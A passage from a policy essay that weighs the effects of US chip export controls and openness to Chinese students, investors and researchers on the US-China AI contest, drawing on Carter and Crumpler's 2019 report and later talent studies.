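After four years of chip controls, Chinese developers can still come close to the best public American models. This counts against any hope that the controls would keep China a generation behind in AI. It is much weaker evidence on whether the controls slowed China down, because nobody knows how large the gap would be without them. Kimi's score also does not show which chips its developers used. They could have trained it on Chinese chips, on Nvidia chips bought before the restrictions, or on rented chips.

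Benchmark scores also leave out much of what companies use chips for. A company short of chips might train one excellent model but run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. And Raschka compared only public models, while the leading American companies have stronger ones they have not released.

Model quality depends on more than chip supply. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind on the same measure, almost twice as far as Kimi, even though export controls do not limit Amazon's access to chips in the United States.

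### Did the controls buy time or speed up decoupling?

Supporters say the controls delayed China's progress. The best evidence is Beijing's decision in July 2026 to allow some imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. The Chinese government badly wanted its companies to use domestic chips, and it would have had little reason to make an exception if those chips had been good enough and plentiful enough for training. The H200 was also two generations older than the systems Nvidia was then preparing to ship to American customers.

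Critics say the controls sped up decoupling, the deliberate separation of the two economies, by giving China a reason to replace American suppliers for good. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Research on an earlier control gives the critics some support. Liu and others (2024) studied a 2007 US rule on exports with possible Chinese military uses and found that Chinese companies exposed to it raised their research spending by roughly 50% and filed more patents.

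The two sides disagree mainly about what China would have done without the controls. Carter and Crumpler argued that it would have pursued independence anyway, and the timing supports them. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014, five years before the Xinjiang listings and eight years before the October 2022 controls. But the study of the 2007 rule suggests that controls increase the effort. Carter and Crumpler would have pointed out that more research and patents do not guarantee better chips, but they do make success more likely over time.

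Both sides could be right, because the controls can leave China short of chips now and make it more independent later. Whether this benefits the United States overall depends on how much the next few years matter. People who expect AI to transform military power by 2030 will value a short delay highly, while those who expect a contest lasting decades will worry more about losing the Chinese market and the leverage that came with it.

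The United States has already lost some of that leverage. In 2019 Washington could threaten Chinese companies by withholding American chips, but in 2026 it offered them H200s and Beijing decided how many to let in. Chinese chipmakers still depend on foreign manufacturing equipment, though, and the United States and its allies have more control over that.

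## Does the United States gain more than it loses from openness to China?

Carter thought the United States gained from Chinese students, researchers and investors, provided that they used their skills and money in America. He argued this in his January 2018 testimony, and he and Crumpler supported it with a survey of Chinese AI in their September 2019 report, *Smart Money on Chinese Advances in AI*. Much of the argument depends on where Chinese researchers choose to work, which has changed since 2019.

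### China's progress as it looked in 2019

Carter and Crumpler collected public figures on research, patents, start-ups and business use of AI, and compared China with the United States and other Western economies. Chinese experts tended to embellish the country's achievements and foreign competitors tended to dismiss them, so Carter and Crumpler also made four trips to China over 18 months to see the technology and interview engineers, investors, officials and journalists. They interviewed people outside China too, including executives of American companies that competed with Chinese ones.

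Microsoft helped to fund the series in which the report appeared. It had an interest in good relations with China, where it has long run research laboratories. According to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), Microsoft has shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important papers, more than any other company.

In July 2017, China's cabinet published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Carter and Crumpler identified four goals in the plan and found uneven progress towards each.

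| China's goal | Signs of progress | Signs of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Become the centre of fundamental AI research | 265 papers accepted at a major 2018 conference, against 268 from the United States | A citation-based rating of 236, against 465 for the United States |
| Lead in applied research and products | 37.1% of the world's AI patent applications, against 24.8% for the United States | Only 37% of Chinese patents kept up for more than five years, against 85.6% of American ones |
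| Build a world-leading AI industry | $4.9 billion raised by AI start-ups in 2017, against $4.4 billion in the United States | Less than a third of American start-up investment in the first half of 2018, and few customers abroad |
| Use AI in traditional industries | Labour shortages and state incentives pushing factories to automate | American industries 3.7 times as digitised |

They thought China was unlikely to reach parity by 2020, as it hoped, but might lead by 2030. One of its main problems was keeping its best people. Of the researchers with papers at the 2018 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in AI, a quarter were born in China, but less than a third of those worked or studied there, and 60% were at American universities or companies. More than half had attended graduate school in the United States, and 78% of that group had stayed to work.

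### Why they did not see a zero-sum contest

Carter and Crumpler argued that not every Chinese advance in AI was an American loss. Nearly 80% of graduate students in American computer science programmes came from abroad, and more than a third came from China. The Chinese search company Baidu had a 200-person laboratory in Silicon Valley, and Google, Microsoft and others ran laboratories in China.

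This argument is convincing for most civilian uses. If a Shanghai company finds a better way to detect tumours in medical scans, American patients can benefit too. It is less convincing for weapons, because military strength is relative, so one country can become less secure even when both improve their weapons. Carter and Crumpler made an exception for unique technologies with direct military applications, which they thought the United States could reasonably withhold.

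Their main distinction was between innovation and misconduct. They objected to China's "illegal and predatory practices" and wrote that its growing contribution to AI was "not the problem". A Chinese company does nothing wrong by hiring good researchers and building a better translation program, but it does by stealing an American competitor's source code. The distinction is less helpful when an engineer legally takes years of American experience to a job in Beijing.

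Carter and Crumpler wanted the United States to spend more on AI research, computing infrastructure and education, and to encourage traditional industries to adopt AI, rather than concentrate on cutting China off. They also wanted immigration rules that let skilled foreigners study and work in the country, and data rules that enabled responsible use rather than only restricting it. They thought President Trump's February 2019 order on AI had named most of the right priorities, but his administration was cutting science and education budgets and tightening visas.

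They put federal spending on AI at $3–5 billion at best, about 0.1% of the budget, and said that even a small sample of Chinese public investments exceeded it. The comparison is misleading because the two largest Chinese pledges, $15 billion from Shanghai and $16 billion from Tianjin, covered ten years and together came to about $3.1 billion a year. These figures do not show that China was spending more, though the case for more American research money does not depend on that.

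### Students, investors and CFIUS

In his 2018 testimony, Carter called it "misguided" to protect American technology by keeping China out. If China wanted to send its brightest students to American universities and invest billions of dollars in American start-ups, he wrote, "so much the better for us". He argued that the government should focus on keeping those graduates in the country, so that they would build businesses and employ Americans.

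Carter was responding to *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, a February 2017 report that Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh wrote for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, which works with technology companies. By Carter's account, they identified more than ten ways in which China acquired American technology, including early investments in start-ups, espionage, cyber theft and attracting engineers and students back to China. They recommended looking at ways to restrict Chinese investment in American technology companies, especially those whose technology could have military uses.

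Carter expected investors to evade such restrictions, because disguising the source of money is easier than investigating it. He also saw no natural limit to the restrictions, because thousands of founders seek capital each year for businesses in AI, robotics and virtual reality, and officials cannot predict which products will have military uses. Restrictions might also lead China to increase espionage and cyber theft, or to spend the money on its own companies instead.

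The most serious of these objections is the problem of where to stop, which resembles Carter's case against technology lists. The objection that investors would evade the rules is weaker. Dean Cheng suggested at the same hearing requiring investment funds to disclose their members and sources of money. Some would lie, but a rule can be worth having if it deters the rest. Carter offered no evidence that restrictions would increase theft, and by his own account China was already stealing technology while its investors faced few limits.

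Carter nevertheless called reform of CFIUS "essential". He supported extending its reviews to joint ventures and to investments too small to give the buyer control. He also asked for "enabling commodities" to be considered, a term the subcommittee's chairwoman, Elise Stefanik, had used for things such as data. His example, according to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript, was the recently blocked acquisition by Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company.

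These positions are consistent if the government treats an investor's money separately from what the investor gets in return. A Chinese fund that buys 5% of a robotics start-up and receives only a share of the profits helps build an American company. If the same stake comes with a board seat and access to the source code, the technology may leave the country, and CFIUS has good reason to examine the deal.

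However, Carter's objections to investment limits also apply to the reviews he supported. An investor who can hide from a ban can also hide from CFIUS, and almost every consumer company holds data that might be useful to someone.

He also told the subcommittee that American quantum researchers often struggled to get money and that many saw Chinese funding as their best option, even though China might co-opt their work. If public funding were easier to get, fewer would face that choice.

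### The case against openness

China can gain a lot from openness without breaking the law. Paul Scharre told the subcommittee that BGI, a Chinese genetics company, had obtained advanced gene-sequencing technology by buying an American company, Complete Genomics, in 2013. China also seems to gain through the education and experience of its entrepreneurs. Investors told Carter and Crumpler in interviews that the more sophisticated backers of Chinese start-ups looked for founders who had studied in the United States or at a leading Western university, or had worked for a major American technology company.

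Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, expects China to keep using espionage, smuggling, forced technology transfers, front companies, acquisitions and programmes to attract foreign scientists. He recommends export controls and limits on American investment in China, so that the United States does not fund its rival's progress. Brown and Singh were concerned instead with Chinese investment in the United States. Carter's testimony gives little reason to oppose limits on American investment in China, since he wanted capital to support American companies. But he and Crumpler counted American stakes in Chinese start-ups among the links that had helped both countries.

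China started the Thousand Talents Program in 2008 to bring back researchers and recruit foreigners, but it had attracted few elite researchers by the time Carter and Crumpler wrote. One Chinese expert who had stayed in the United States told them that top researchers could get funding there without worrying about air quality, food safety or intellectual freedom.

Military-civil fusion, China's policy of using commercial technology to strengthen its armed forces, makes it harder to treat civilian cooperation as harmless. A Chinese graduate of an American university might join a drone company that later supplies the army. In *The Power of Innovation*, a CSIS study, Kennedy (2026) found that the policy had probably not improved Chinese weapons systems substantially, and that distrust between the military and private companies had held it back. But he thought commercial companies had probably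 contributed substantially in AI, satellites, reusable rockets and drones. He recommends "calibrated coupling", in which the United States adjusts its ties with China according to the risks and benefits in each field. This is close to Carter's position, although Kennedy puts more weight on differences between industries.

Theft does happen. In 2024, the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. A ban on Chinese investment would not have stopped an employee from copying files, but better company security might have. Prosecutors have also accused innocent people. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, note that many of the prominent cases against Chinese researchers collapsed on further investigation. In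 a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Such investigations can drive away some of the people Carter wanted to keep.

### Do Chinese researchers stay?

Most Chinese researchers already established in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked 100 researchers with first degrees from Chinese universities who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

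This is good evidence for Carter's view that the United States can keep the people it trains, but a headcount gives every researcher equal weight. One of the ten who left, Yang Zhilin, returned to China after earning a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Nobody can say how much of Moonshot's success depends on his American training, but a single departure can clearly matter a great deal.

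The study also provides little information on younger researchers who never came to the United States. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. It found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022. Among researchers with Chinese first degrees, the share working in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025.

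China is also educating many more of these researchers. Its graduates made up 57% of the group in 2025, up from 46% in 2022. The share of the group who graduated in China but work elsewhere therefore fell only from about 20% to about 18%. China's lead comes mostly from a larger supply of researchers at home, and much less from a decline in those working abroad.

The Carnegie study reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures reflect moves over whole careers rather than annual migration, since they roughly match the difference between the number of researchers working in each country and the number who took their first degree there. The American surplus could therefore last for years after new arrivals slowed.

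The comparison over time requires caution. The 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the 2025 data came from career histories that researchers had entered themselves. Conference data also exclude researchers whose employers do not let them publish. Companies publishing less could account for some of the change in the leading workplace from Google in 2022 to Peking University in 2025.

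American companies still depend heavily on Chinese talent. A leaked list suggested that half of the original team at Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 of a Washington Post article by Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie study. The summary also cites an Economist analysis that found 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university.

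Chinese companies depend much less on American training. In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Johnston and Zegart traced the careers of researchers credited on seven papers by DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open model rivalled the best American ones in January 2025. Of the 271 researchers with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. American visa rules could not have kept their skills from DeepSeek, because they had not trained in the United States.

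Eighty of DeepSeek's authors had held an American affiliation at some point, and most of those eighty were now in China. Johnston and Zegart take this as a sign that the United States has trouble keeping researchers. But people who work for a Chinese company are likely to live in China, so a study of DeepSeek's authors misses most researchers who stayed in America. Sheehan and Zhuang chose their group before anyone in it had left, which makes it a better guide to how often researchers return to China.

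### What have visa limits done?

Carter and Crumpler predicted that the Trump administration's restrictions on Chinese students and workers might do more to keep talent in China than Beijing's own programmes. In 2020, the administration barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that supported military-civil fusion. Chinese researchers have also reported long visa delays and said they fear travelling abroad in case officials do not let them back in.

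The Carnegie study names tighter visa rules and the growth of jobs in China's AI industry as likely reasons why more Chinese researchers stay in China, but it does not separate the two effects. The pandemic also closed borders for much of the period, and flights between the countries remained scarce afterwards. The prediction was right about the direction of change, but it is unclear how much visa policy contributed.

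The administration has since proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large research grants, although The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China has had trouble attracting foreigners. But China can still benefit from American restrictions without recruiting many foreign researchers, because its own graduates can stay in China.

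Ma has called for an end to the 2020 restrictions on graduate students. The case for keeping some of the restrictions is strongest for applicants with known military links, since a few may take sensitive knowledge home. For most computer science students, the evidence on who stays supports Carter's view. Those who come to the United States will probably stay, and turning them away leaves them available to Chinese companies.

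### Does the United States still gain from open research?

When Carter and Crumpler wrote, the United States produced the most influential AI research and published much of it. Leading American companies now keep their best models closed, while Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba let anyone download theirs. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American start-ups build on these Chinese models because they perform well and cost less.

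Chinese developers' release of model weights strengthens the claim that AI is not zero-sum, because American companies can now benefit directly from Chinese work. But it also gives Chinese developers influence. Williams warns that cheap, accessible models could win users around the world and erode American leadership. The weights also don't give American companies the data or all the methods used to build a model, and Chinese developers could stop releasing new versions.

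Secrecy at American companies weakens one part of the argument for openness. Researchers anywhere can learn from a published paper, but a company's unpublished methods spread mainly when employees leave or someone steals them. Each departure may therefore do more harm than it did in 2019. That makes it more valuable to keep Chinese researchers in the United States, but it also gives companies more reason to limit what each employee can see.

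The argument still holds for university research, which Lewis also wanted to leave free of controls. Universities publish their results and train students, so they gain little from secrecy and lose a lot if good applicants go elsewhere. But outsiders can now learn less from open university research about how to build the most advanced models, because companies do much of that work in private.
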